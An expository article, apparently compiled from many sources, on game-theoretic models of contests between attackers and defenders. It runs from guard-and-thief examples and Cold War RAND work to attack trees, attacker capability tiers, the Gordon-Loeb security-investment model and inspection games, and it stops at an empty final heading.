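# Modelling contests between attackers and defenders: aims, abilities, costs and unequal resources

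## What an attacker-defender model is and where the method came from

An attacker-defender model is a mathematical description of a contest in which one side tries to take, damage or get into something and the other side tries to stop it. The modeller writes down what each side wants, what it can do and what its actions cost, and works out how each would act if it expected the other to act sensibly too. Analysts have built such models for air raids, missile defence, counterterrorism and computer networks. Most of the mathematics comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend partly on what others decide.

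### One guard, two doors

A building has two doors, with goods worth 3 behind door A and goods worth 1 behind door B. Each night, one guard can watch one door and one thief can try one door, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. If the thief tries the unguarded door, he takes everything behind it; otherwise he gets nothing.

The guard and the thief are the players, and the door each picks is that player's action. A payoff is the value of an outcome to a player, less what the player spent. Here nobody spends anything, so the thief's payoff is his haul and the guard's payoff is the same number with a minus sign. Game theorists call a contest of this kind, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, a zero-sum game. The thief's haul in each case is:

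| | Thief tries A | Thief tries B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard at A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Guard at B** | 3 | 0 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. If the guard stands at A, the thief's best response is B, and the guard's best response to that is B. The thief then prefers A, the guard follows, and the cycle repeats. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. No pair of fixed choices in this table is an equilibrium.

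The guard can solve this with a mixed strategy, a plan that picks among actions at random with chosen probabilities. Suppose she stands at A with probability *p*. A thief then expects to gain 3(1 − *p*) by trying A and *p* by trying B. He will choose the door with the larger expected gain, so the guard does best to make the two equal: 3(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 3/4. She covers A three nights in four, and the thief expects 0.75 at either door. If she stood at A every night, she would lose 1 each night. If she tossed a fair coin, she would lose 1.5 a night on average, because the thief would always try A.

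By the same calculation, the thief should try the poorer door three nights in four, because the guard is mostly at A. If he tried A more than one night in four, she would do better by always staying there. For example, if he split his visits evenly, a guard who never left A would hold him to 0.5.

Williams (1954), in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer for lay readers, set the same problem with two military installations, one worth three times the other. He measured the result by the value that survived, and the defender keeps 3¼ out of 4 on average. Williams also worked out that the defender has to hide only her current choice, even if the enemy knows her odds and her whole past record. If a chance device makes that choice, a spy cannot learn it in advance.

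The figure of 0.75 is an average over many nights, and a player who could not survive one bad night should not rely on it. Williams compared an even chance of winning or losing 1 with an even chance of winning or losing 1,000. Both average zero, but the second can ruin a player of limited means. The modeller can account for this by setting each payoff to what the outcome is worth to the player. Williams conceded that once the modeller does this for both sides, the game will probably no longer be zero-sum, because one side's gain will not equal the other's loss.

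### Why a fixed hazard is a different problem

Ordinary risk analysis multiplies the probability of each mishap by the damage it would do and puts protection where the product is largest. It takes the probabilities as given, which is reasonable for floods. Suppose the building's records show the thief trying door A nine nights in ten. The expected losses are 2.7 a night at A and 0.1 at B, so the manager posts the guard permanently at A and expects to lose 0.1 a night. But the thief chose those frequencies under the old arrangements. Once he notices the guard, he moves to B, and the loss is 1 a night, ten times the forecast.

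The opposite mistake is to use game theory when no opponent is making choices. Williams gives the example of a photographer who cannot remember whether he diluted his developer. Developing for 15 minutes gives a picture worth 10 if the liquid is at full strength and 6 if it is diluted; 30 minutes gives 2 or 9. If he treats the problem as a game against a hostile Nature, he should choose randomly between 15 and 30 minutes at odds of 7 to 4, for an average of about 7.1. But no opponent chose the developer's strength, and a photographer who was 90 per cent sure it was at full strength would average 9.6 by developing for 15 minutes every time.

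To predict what the thief will choose, the modeller needs to know his aims, abilities and costs, and the guard's best choice changes with each. If he wants only a certain document behind door B, she should stand at B. If he brings an accomplice and they try both doors at once, she should stand at A every night and leave B unguarded. If each attempt carries an expected punishment of 0.8, he stays at home rather than try for a haul of 0.75. Military applications have the same structure. Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Game Theory in defence applications*, found that the value of targets, the value of resources and the priority of objectives usually shape the payoffs.

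### From Borel to RAND

In 1921 the French mathematician Émile Borel described a game, later known as the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide fixed budgets among several battlefields without seeing each other's division. The larger force on each battlefield wins it. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, count this among the first problems of modern game theory. Borel's contribution to the modelling of conflict was the budget, which makes each side consider all its battlefields together because a unit sent to one is unavailable for the others.

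Borel began the systematic theory of games, according to Bellman's *The Theory of Games* (1957), and John von Neumann independently proved its foundational result. He showed that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, there is an average payoff that one side can guarantee itself and the other can stop it from exceeding, provided both may randomise. In the two-door example, that payoff is 0.75. John Nash later extended the idea of equilibrium to games that are not zero-sum, proving that at least one equilibrium exists whenever each player has finitely many actions.

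The British engineer Frederick Lanchester had taken a quite different approach in 1916, with equations for the rate at which two fighting forces destroy each other. Lanchester's forces have numbers and firepower, but their commanders make no choices once the fighting starts. The equations describe the forces' abilities in some detail but not their aims.

RAND, the research organisation that advised the US Air Force, worked heavily on game theory in its early years. Norman Dalkey, who worked there, recalled in a talk (Dalkey 1964, *Games and Simulations*) that game theory was attractive because it was the first model that seemed to suit processes in which "the variables were partially under control of an opponent". It also offered a safe strategy, since a player who followed the solution could only gain from the enemy's mistakes. RAND's mathematicians solved some general attack-defence games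 and several duels over the timing of missile fire. They also solved a simplified air war, after trial runs on an analogue computer and then an IBM 701.

The enthusiasm then faded, and Dalkey gives two reasons. Games with much military content proved too hard to compute, especially when both sides had attacking and defending forces. Also, unlike single battles, wars are generally not zero-sum, because both sides can lose disastrously.

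Dalkey illustrated the second difficulty with nuclear war. Each side can aim mostly at the other's weapons or mostly at what the other values, such as its cities. Neither side can destroy enough weapons to save itself if the enemy attacks cities, so in the simplest payoff table aiming at cities is never the worse choice, and both sides end in ruin. Dalkey then assumed that each side gives damage to itself more and more weight as the damage nears a level from which that side could not recover. In a symmetrical example, this produced an equilibrium in which each side allots 37.5 per cent of its effort to the enemy's weapons and neither suffers critical damage. Dalkey warned that the new payoffs probably vastly oversimplified national aims, but changing the assumed aims was enough to avoid mutual destruction in the example, without any change in forces.

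Others at RAND also worked on contests with partly shared interests. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Game Theory*, discussed two-person games that are not zero-sum as part of a planned book on military planning. The best-known treatment is Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A later edition (Schelling, 1980) includes a part titled "A Reorientation of Game Theory". Schelling treated most conflicts as a kind of bargaining, in which the two sides want different things but both want to avoid the worst outcome. Threats, promises and commitments then become actions in their own right. A zero-sum game cannot represent a threat to do something that hurts both sides.

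### Capabilities and intentions

Officers made decisions of this sort long before they used matrices. Under US doctrine, a commander was to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success, given everything the enemy could do. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, compared this rule with von Neumann's theory, using two decisions from the Second World War, and found them closely analogous, since both involve judging each option by how it fares against the enemy's best reply.

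One of the two was the Battle of the Bismarck Sea. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) explains it step by step. Early in 1943, a Japanese convoy had to make a three-day voyage from Rabaul to Lae, passing either north or south of New Britain. American aircraft could cover one route, and a wrong guess would lose them a day of bombing. Cloud would hide the northern route for the first day. Covering the north therefore gave two days of bombing whichever way the convoy went. Covering the south gave three days if the convoy went south and only one if it went north.

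The American commander's worst case was two days in the north and one in the south, and the Japanese commander's was two days in the north and three in the south, so both should go north. The outcomes they can guarantee themselves are both two days, which game theorists call a saddle point, and neither side has any reason to randomise. Both did go north, and the convoy lost all its transports and half its escorts.

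Doctrine of this kind looks at what the enemy *can* do. Haywood pointed out that game theory also lets a commander measure the risk of acting on what he thinks the enemy *intends*. In the Bismarck Sea, covering the south would have given a better result on average only if the American commander thought the southern route more likely than not. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, recounts Haywood's example of the danger of neglecting capabilities: American plans before Pearl Harbor made no allowance for Japan's ability to bomb Hawaii. Cantwell adds that a commander seldom has the forces to cover everything an enemy could do.

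One battle that matches its table is weak evidence for the theory, and according to *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* (1990), facts that emerged long after Haywood wrote change the interpretation of his historical case. Filling in the table is also a problem. For the German army's choices at Tannenberg in 1914, Cantwell ranked 24 combinations of German and Russian plans from worst to best and fed the ranks into a computer as payoffs. The result was a mixed strategy of defending along the Vistula 92.3 per cent of the time and attacking in the north 7.7 per cent of the time. Such precise figures mean very little, because ranks don't show how much better one outcome is than another, and averaging them assumes that every step up the list is worth the same.

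In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer put capability and intent into a single formula, "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the defence analyst's adage that threat equals capability times intent back to this formula. Because the terms are multiplied, the perceived threat is zero if either estimate is zero. Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted states to hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced capability. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended instead through a change in intent, when the Soviet Union fell. The words "perception" and "estimated" show that threat is one side's judgement, which may be wrong. The formula leaves out costs and the other side's response, so an analyst can use it to rank enemies but not to predict what any of them will do.

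Military colleges teach a scheme that starts from one's own side. Students at the U.S. Army War College (2010) learn from Arthur Lykke, a retired colonel who taught there, that strategy consists of ends (what to achieve), ways (how to do it) and means (the resources to use). Lykke drew these as the legs of a stool that tilts if one is too short, with the tilt representing risk. In an attacker-defender model, ends are objectives, ways are part of capability and means are part of the budget. Planners consider cost separately, by testing whether the result justifies it. In the same college's guide, David Jablonsky calls the scheme a reworking of the old definition of strategy as the relation of ends to means. The scheme makes planners check whether their resources fit the aim, but it has no separate element for the enemy, whose possible responses have to be counted under risk.

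### The enemy knows the system

Cryptographers separately reached a similar way of thinking. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist writing on military ciphers, argued that a cipher system should stay safe even if the enemy obtained it. Only the key, a short secret that the users can easily change, should need protecting. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built the same assumption, that the enemy knows the system, into a mathematical theory of secrecy. Shannon's enemy even knows the probability with which the sender picks each key. Williams's defender is in nearly the same position, since she can publish her odds as long as she hides tonight's choice.

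Later cryptographers made the attacker's abilities part of the definition of security, beginning with work by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in the early 1980s. In one standard definition, the attacker can have any messages encrypted. He then chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and has to say which it is. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing time can do noticeably better than guessing. This definition specifies the attacker's objective, capability and computing budget precisely enough for a proof.

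This tradition leaves out any estimate of intent. It requires safety against every attacker within the stated limits, a much stricter form of the old military rule of planning against capabilities. The drawback is that the proof covers only the listed abilities. Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues (2019), in *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity*, raise the same difficulty for equilibrium, which presumes that the players know all the possible moves, when some of the largest security problems come from moves that nobody anticipated. Paul Kocher gave cryptographers a clear example in 1996, when he showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by timing a device's calculations.

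## Describing both sides: aims, abilities, knowledge and costs

Before working out how two sides will respond to each other, a modeller writes a profile of each. The thief in the two-door example needed only a few entries, but most profiles are longer. The objective covers what the side is trying to achieve, what it counts as winning and how much winning is worth to it. Capability covers the actions that the side's skills, tools, access and knowledge allow, with a cost for each action. The profile also includes the side's budget, which is the total resources it can commit, and its beliefs about its opponent, including mistaken ones. Estimating these values is a separate and harder task.

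### One template for both sides

The fullest template comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons agency. Merkle (2006), in *Extended Defense Systems*, devised a "grammar" for describing attacks on high-security sites. It has the same six sets of entries for attacker and defender: objectives, knowledge, veracity, plans, resources and skills. Merkle filled them in for a fictional raid on a desert facility called Dinero, roughly as follows:

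| | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Objectives** | Cause spectacular explosions with some deaths; broadcast a video | Keep the site working; prevent serious damage, leaks of secrets and the capture of key staff |
| **Knowledge** | Camera footage, maps, guards' routines | Police and intelligence updates, profiles of known groups |
| **Veracity** | Accurate, except about the machine guns | Accurate in general, but blank on this group |
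| **Plans** | Shoot the outer guard, then send two truck bombs downhill | Keep two guards at the outer gate and watch it by video |
| **Resources** | Fit and motivated people, two pickups, home-made bombs | Guard posts, perimeter sensors, machine guns |
| **Skills** | High, except in setting off the second bomb and escaping | High on paper, low on the day |

Veracity is how well a side's beliefs match the truth. Merkle separates it from knowledge because an attacker may act confidently on something false, such as a stolen blueprint that the owner had doctored. Each task has three skill estimates: how well the side expects to perform it, how well it does perform it, and how well the opponent expects it to. The last is blank if the opponent never thought of the task, which is how the profile represents surprise. Some knowledge and resources appear only during the attack, such as a hidden firing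 position or a vehicle that the attackers seize.

Merkle also sets out the states a person can pass through. An attacker starts neutral, forms an intention to attack, collects information on a target, and then launches the attack, which ends in success, defeat or withdrawal. Defenders move from willingness to readiness, and then to active defence once they conclude that an attack is under way. The two sides can therefore be at different stages. At Dinero, the attackers had shot the outer guard and were driving towards the site while its main guard force was still on routine watch. People can also change sides, as defectors or as insiders planted in the other group. By tracing these states, a defender can see where an attack could be stopped early. Merkle judges that sensors on the ridge overlooking Dinero could have foiled the plot while the attackers were still planning it.

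Merkle's scheme allows both sides to win or both to lose, which a zero-sum game cannot represent. At Dinero both sides won, because the attackers got the explosions and video they wanted and the defenders kept the site running, although two guards died and the police arrested two of the three attackers. Both sides would lose if, for example, burglars failed to open a vault but burned down the building in the attempt.

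The template does not record prices or the relative worth of objectives. Each objective is either achieved or missed, and a win counts the same whether or not the attackers are arrested. An analyst can use the template to describe the raid in detail, but not to calculate whether the same three people would have chosen another target if there had been sensors on the ridge.

### Turning a profile into a payoff

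For that calculation, the modeller has to put rewards and costs on one scale. Liu and Zang (2003), in *Incentive-Based Modeling and Inference of Attacker Intent, Objectives, and Strategies*, did this for attacks on computer systems. They treat every intent as a wish for some reward, such as money, fame or emotional satisfaction. The attacker's objective is to get as much reward as possible after costs, which include the risk of being traced and arrested. He also faces constraints. Money can ease some of these, such as a lack of hardware or time, but not others, such as a lack of secret tools or the limits set by his faith. His strategy is a set of rules for what to do at each stage, depending on what the defender does.

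In its simplest form, the attacker's payoff from an attack is

payoff = *pV* − *c* − *qF*

where *p* is the probability of success, *V* is what success is worth to him, *c* is the cost of the effort, *q* is the probability of punishment and *F* is how heavily he would weigh it. Suppose a burglar values the contents of a house at $10,000, has a 40 per cent chance of getting them, and spends $500 on tools and time. He runs a 20 per cent risk of a conviction that he considers as bad as losing $15,000. His payoff is 4,000 − 500 − 3,000 = $500, so he tries. If a better lock cuts his chance to 30 per cent, the payoff falls to −$500 and he stays at home. A burglar who did not mind prison would still expect to gain $2,500 and would try anyway.

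Liu and Zang also allow the modeller to divide the reward by the cost instead of subtracting the cost. The two methods can rank attacks differently. A fraud that costs $1 and brings in $100 has a much higher ratio than a raid that costs $5,000 and brings in $10,000, but the raid makes a larger profit. Subtraction suits an attacker choosing a single operation, while the ratio suits one with a tight budget who can repeat the cheap operation many times.

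The defender's payoff has the same structure. It is the negative of the expected loss (the probability of a successful attack times the loss it would cause), minus the cost of the defence. The loss from a successful attack need not equal the attacker's *V*. A stolen laptop may bring a thief $300 but cost a hospital far more in lost records.

Liu and Zang warn that analysts who judge rewards by their own values will badly misread the attacker. Their own measure of reward has this problem, because they calculate the attacker's gain from the damage to security properties that the defender cares about, such as confidentiality and availability. By that measure the Dinero attackers achieved little, since the site kept working, even though they met all their own objectives. It is safer to record *V*, as valued by the attacker, separately from the defender's loss, even if the two turn out to be equal.

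Liu and Zang's worked example shows how much an omitted cost can matter. An attacker floods websites with traffic from hijacked computers, and routers respond by throttling suspicious traffic. Half of the attacker's payoff depends on the share of network capacity he occupies, and half on the share of legitimate demand he blocks. Liu and Zang simulated a network of 64 source computers, with ten defence settings and up to 40 attack strategies, and found 48 equilibria. In 99 per cent of them, the attacker used 32 hijacked machines rather than 12. But the payoff leaves out the cost of the machines, so the result is a poor guide to how an attacker who has to rent them would behave.

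### Pricing the ways in

The cost *c* depends on the method of attack, and a modeller can compare methods with an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top, with the ways of reaching it branching out below. To open a safe, someone could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be badly installed. Each of these may branch again. The cost of reaching a goal is that of the cheapest branch if the branches are alternatives, or the sum of their costs if the attacker must complete them all. For example, an eavesdropper who wants the combination must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud, so the cost of eavesdropping is the sum of the two.

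In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person better, the bribe might rise to $80,000, but the attacker could instead spend $60,000 on hiring thugs to threaten someone. A defender who considered only bribery would think the pay rise had added $60,000 to the cost of the cheapest such attack, when it had added $40,000.

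Schneier also labels the branches with other information, including skill, special equipment, legality and risk. The modeller then strikes out whatever a given attacker cannot or will not do. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, some terrorists will accept death, and bored graduate students will probably not try blackmail. Costs also vary with the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* points out that cost estimates for a tree may assume that the attacker hires other people. For a skilled intruder working alone, hours may be a better measure than dollars.

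An attack tree describes capability and cost well, but it assumes the attacker's goal. Schneier suggests that the owner of a safe holding $100,000 need only worry about attacks that cost less than that. This works for thieves, but not for a spy who wants one document inside. The analyst can represent the defender's moves only by changing a number and recalculating. The tree also contains only the attacks that somebody thought of, so Schneier recommends passing it to other people to find gaps, over several months if necessary.

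### Grading attackers by level

Drawing a tree for every possible attacker takes time, and the details of the most dangerous ones are often classified. Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, also at Sandia, wanted a way to warn power companies about an attacker's abilities without naming the group. Their *Categorizing Threat* (2007) sorts attackers into eight levels by commitment (intensity, stealth and time) and resources (technical staff, knowledge and access). A level 1 attacker has hundreds of technical staff, can prepare for years or decades and scores high on everything else. A level 8 attacker is one person or a few people who can prepare for days or weeks and score low throughout.

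The order is based on professional judgement and is less obvious for the middle levels. Level 7 attackers have more people than level 6 attackers and can prepare for longer, but they know less. Ranking them lower means assuming that knowledge matters more than numbers and preparation time.

Duggan and colleagues leave out motivation and goals because they consider them too subjective. They keep intensity, which includes willingness to accept prison or death, so a modeller can get some idea of *F* from the matrix but none of *V*. They also leave money out of the levels, partly because the value of currency changes over time, and treat funding as something that can strengthen other attributes.

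RAND included money in its 2024 report on securing AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. It defines five classes of operation:

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Amateur** | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| **2. Professional opportunist** | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure |
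| **3. Crime syndicate or insider** | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead |
| **4. Leading state-backed group** | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| **5. Top-priority state operation** | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

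Each class includes the capacities of those below it, so a defender can plan for the strongest class it means to stop. But a single scale has to cover people, money, skill and access, which do not always increase together. The third class, for example, includes both disgruntled employees and criminal gangs. They have little in common as attackers, but RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment. RAND then asked experts how feasible 38 methods of attack were for each class, and scored each method by the member of the class best able to use it. The third class is therefore scored as a composite attacker with an employee's access and a gang's money. This is a cautious basis for planning defences, but it overstates what most single attackers in the class could do.

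Attackers do not always need a large budget. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same five classes to the theft of research ideas. Their experts judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes.

### What a level cannot tell the defender

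Tiered profiles leave out most of the attacker's motives, so a high level does not mean that an attack is likely. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 fourth-class operations a year and that they reserve the fifth class for a handful of priorities. An organisation that a fifth-class operation could easily defeat may never be a valuable enough target for one. Observed actions reveal only a little more about intent. Liu and Zang note that the same attack may come from someone showing off, someone trying to alert the administrator to a flaw, a terrorist or a business rival.

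There may also be several types of attacker at once, and averaging them can give the wrong answer. Suppose success has an expected value of 5 to every potential attacker and the effort costs 1. Nine in ten fear a punishment with an expected cost of 6, and the tenth does not care about punishment. The nine have a payoff of −2 and do not attack, while the tenth has a payoff of 4 and does. A model with one average attacker would use an expected punishment of 5.4, which gives a payoff of −1.4, and would predict no attacks. Game theorists handle this with a Bayesian game, in which a player does not know its opponent's type and assigns a probability to each possibility. In Liu and Zang's simulation, the defence assigns a probability of 1 per cent to a given computer being hostile.

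An attacker profile also needs a budget. If the attacker can bring unlimited force to every site, he takes them all however the defender arranges her guards, so she can't use the model to choose between arrangements. Even a rough limit, like those in RAND's classes, rules out some attacks and lets her compare defences.

In a 2007 model from Towson University, the weights each side put on the model's components determined its strategy when values were near average, and its capabilities did not. The condition about average values is important. Suppose an attacker gives money a weight of 3 and publicity a weight of 1, and has an even chance of success at a raid for either. Multiplying weight by chance gives the raid for money a score of 1.5 and the raid for publicity 0.5. If the chances change modestly, to 40 per cent for money and 60 per cent for publicity, money still leads by 1.2 to 0.6,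 whereas swapping the weights reverses the choice. But if the chances are 20 per cent for money and 80 per cent for publicity, publicity leads by 0.8 to 0.6 because of the difference in ability. Weights alone are therefore not a reliable guide when a modeller expects the two sides to be very unequal.

### Three forms of resource asymmetry

Resource asymmetry is a difference between the sides in budget, in cost per unit of effort, or in the effect of each unit. The three combine as

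effective effort = (budget ÷ cost per unit) × effect per unit

If a defender has a budget of 100 and an attacker has 50, and all else is equal, the defender can field twice the force. If the attacker pays half as much per unit, both can buy the same number of units. If the attacker pays the same price but each of his units is twice as effective, the sides are again equal.

Low unit costs can come from earlier investment. RAND gives the example of an analyst who estimates that a way of breaking into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state agency that already maintains such tools can use them many times, so one more attack costs it far less.

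When both sides spend everything they have, only their effective effort matters, but when they can keep what they do not spend, a larger budget and a lower cost have different effects. A burglar with a million dollars will still not spend $500 to steal something worth $300 to him, but he may go ahead if the job costs $100.

Unequal resources are distinct from unequal stakes, where one side cares more about winning, and from unequal information. The Dinero defenders had at least eight officers on duty and better weapons, while the attackers had three people in the field and two old pickups. The attackers succeeded because they had watched the site for months and because their objective did not require them to capture or destroy it. Describing the two sides only by their resources would leave out both reasons. Merkle's template lists motivation and ideology under resources, which can cause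 some confusion because they also affect how much a side wants to win.

Information can also make each unit more effective. The Dinero attackers knew that the second guard at the outer gate usually came late on Tuesdays, so one man with a pistol was enough. The modeller can enter this advantage as better information or as a greater effect per unit, but doing both would count it twice.

### The standard example

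A simple case isolates the effect of budget. A defender with 100 units of resource and an attacker with 50 contest ten sites of equal value:

| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Keep as many sites as possible | Take as many sites as possible |
| **Value of each site** | 1 | 1 |
| **Capability** | Put effort at any of the ten sites | Put effort at any of the ten sites |
| **Budget** | 100 | 50 |
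| **Cost per unit of effort** | 1 | 1 |
| **Effect per unit** | Equal | Equal |
| **Knowledge** | Both budgets and all the values | Both budgets and all the values |
| **Expected punishment** | None | None |

One side has twice the other's budget, and neither has any other advantage. In the basic version, unspent units are worth nothing, so both sides spend their whole budgets. The attacker's payoff is the expected number of sites he takes, and the defender loses each site the attacker gains.

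Changing one entry can change the contest substantially. If the attacker needs only one site to win, the defender has a weakest-link objective and must hold all ten sites with the same 100 units. If instead each site is worth 5 to her and 1 to him, the stakes are unequal, but the ratio of resources is still two to one.

Suppose the defender splits her budget evenly, putting 10 units at each site. The attacker can then put 12.5 units on each of four sites and outnumber her there, despite having half her budget. Whether he takes all four depends on two things missing from the table: whether he can see her arrangement before he commits, and whether 12.5 units always beat 10 or only improve his odds.

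## Deciding whether the attacker reacts, who moves first and who sees what

In the standard example, the attacker can be sure of outnumbering the defender at four sites only if he sees how she has divided her units. If she divides them unevenly and he can't see how, he may send his units to the wrong places. A storm of the same strength would hit sites regardless of how she defended them. The modeller therefore has to decide whether the attacker reacts to the defence and, if so, whether he chooses before or after seeing it.

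### An attacker who does not react

Companies often treat attacks as a hazard with a known probability. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should then spend. The firm holds some information, such as a customer list. An attack comes with probability *t* and causes a loss of *λ* if it succeeds, and under the present defences it succeeds with probability *v*. The firm cannot change *t*, so Gordon and Loeb combine the first two numbers into *L* = *tλ*. Without further spending, the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), which they call the breach function, and the net benefit is

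[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, describes a fictional company with a database worth $100 million and a 20 per cent chance of a breach, so the expected loss is $20 million. Spending *z* million dollars divides the chance of a breach by 1 + *z*. The first million reduces the expected loss by $10 million, the second by $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by $1 million. A fifth million would reduce it by only $0.7 million, so the company spends $4 million, or 20 per cent of its initial expected loss.

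Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss for two families of breach function:

*S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β*, with *α* > 0 and *β* ≥ 1

*S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1), with *α* > 0

Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge independently extended the rule to all breach functions that are log-convex in *z*, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022). Log-convex means that each further dollar removes at most as large a share of the remaining risk as the dollar before it.

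The bound follows in a few lines. Let *z** be the best amount, *S** the chance of a breach that remains, and *r* the rate at which spending is still removing that remaining risk, as a share per dollar. The last dollar saves one dollar, so *rS*L* = 1. Every earlier dollar removed risk at a rate of at least *r*, so *S** is at most *v*e^(−*rz**). Therefore

*z** = (*rz**)*S*L* ≤ *vL* × (*rz**)e^(−*rz**)

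The expression *x*e^(−*x*) is largest at *x* = 1, where it equals 1/*e*, so *z** cannot exceed *vL*/*e*.

The 37 per cent rule fails for some other breach functions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considered threats that a firm can remove almost entirely for a finite sum, so that the last dollars remove a growing share of what remains. Willemson found functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but for which the optimal spending is close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises that to nearly 100 per cent. Willemson also notes that nobody has shown real defences to follow either of the original families, so a firm should not treat 37 per cent as a budget rule.

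A more robust lesson is that the weakest system is not always the best place to spend. In the second family, with *α* = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, the best amount to spend is zero if *v* is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell a business unit, which can leak through so many people that watching them all would cost more than it saved.

The larger problem is the fixed *t*. Ebel and Mitra replaced it with an attacker who decides how many times to try, adapting a weapons model first posed at RAND around 1951. Each attempt costs him *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and he gains *G* if at least one succeeds. With *y* attempts, his payoff is

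*G*[1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*] − *cy*

The attacker's best response is to make no attempts if *s* is at or below 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*). This level of defence is the deterrence threshold.

One set of Ebel and Mitra's numbers shows how much the attacker's reaction matters. A successful attack costs the firm 10 and gains the attacker 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1, and if the firm spends *z*, the chance of success per attempt falls from 75 per cent to 75/(1 + *z*) per cent. A firm that expected exactly one attempt would follow Gordon and Loeb and spend 1.7. This would cut the chance of success to 27 per cent and bring the firm's expected total cost, spending plus remaining losses, to 4.5. But an attacker who sees this spending makes about 3.6 attempts (Ebel and Mitra allow fractions) and gets in with probability 69 per cent, which raises the firm's expected total cost to 8.6. The firm would do better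 to spend 6.9, which cuts the chance per attempt to just under 10 per cent and stops the attacks. That spending is 92 per cent of 7.5, the expected loss from one attempt if the firm spends nothing.

Spending too little to deter the attacker can even increase the number of attempts. In this example, the attacker makes 1.9 attempts if the firm spends nothing. As the firm spends more, the number rises to 3.7 and then falls to zero. Ebel and Mitra proved that, for a broad class of breach functions, the firm should pay for full deterrence, spend one particular intermediate amount, or spend nothing. In another of their examples, each side has $100,000 at stake and an attempt costs $10,000. The firm should pay for deterrence if its initial vulnerability is below about 0.8, the level at which deterrence costs nearly $94,000, and spend nothing if it is higher.

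### Choosing at the same time

In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker knows how secure the system is before he acts. In many contests, neither side can see what the other has chosen. Inspections are a well-studied case, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who would gain by breaking a rule. Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn first studied such games for arms-reduction treaties, according to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), and later applications include tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

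Suppose a factory can treat its waste or dump it, and an inspector can visit or stay away. In each cell of this table, the inspector's payoff comes first:

| | Factory complies | Factory dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −2, 0 | −10, −30 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |

The factory would comply if the inspector always visited, making the visits a waste of money, and would dump if she never visited. In equilibrium both randomise. She visits with the probability *q* that leaves the factory indifferent between dumping and complying, so 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q* = 0 and *q* = 1/4. The factory dumps with the probability *p* that leaves her indifferent between visiting and not visiting, so −2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = −20*p* and *p* = 1/6. Her average payoff is −3.3.

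Each side's odds depend on the *other* side's payoffs, so a heavier fine doesn't reduce dumping. If the fine lowers the factory's payoff when caught from −30 to −70, the inspector visits only one time in eight, but the factory still dumps one time in six. The inspector's average payoff is still −3.3.

Inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to use over a longer period. In Dresher's game, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, the other side can count the visits and commits at most one violation. The smallest interesting case has two days and one visit. Suppose the game is zero-sum and the violator gains 1 if he gets away with it, loses 1 if he is caught and gets 0 if he obeys. If he waits until the second day, he can safely break the rule if the inspector has already used her visit. Otherwise he knows she will come that day, so he obeys. Let *q* be the chance of a visit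 on the first day. His average gain is 1 − 2*q* if he breaks the rule on the first day and *q* if he waits. The inspector keeps the larger of these as small as possible by setting *q* = 1/3, which gives him an average gain of 1/3.

*Inspector Leadership* questions whether inspections should be modelled as zero-sum. Both sides want to avoid false alarms, and in practice the inspected party nearly always obeys the law. In the factory example, both sides are content if the factory complies and nobody visits. The inspector can get close to that outcome if she commits to a strategy before the factory chooses, rather than at the same time.

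### Committing first

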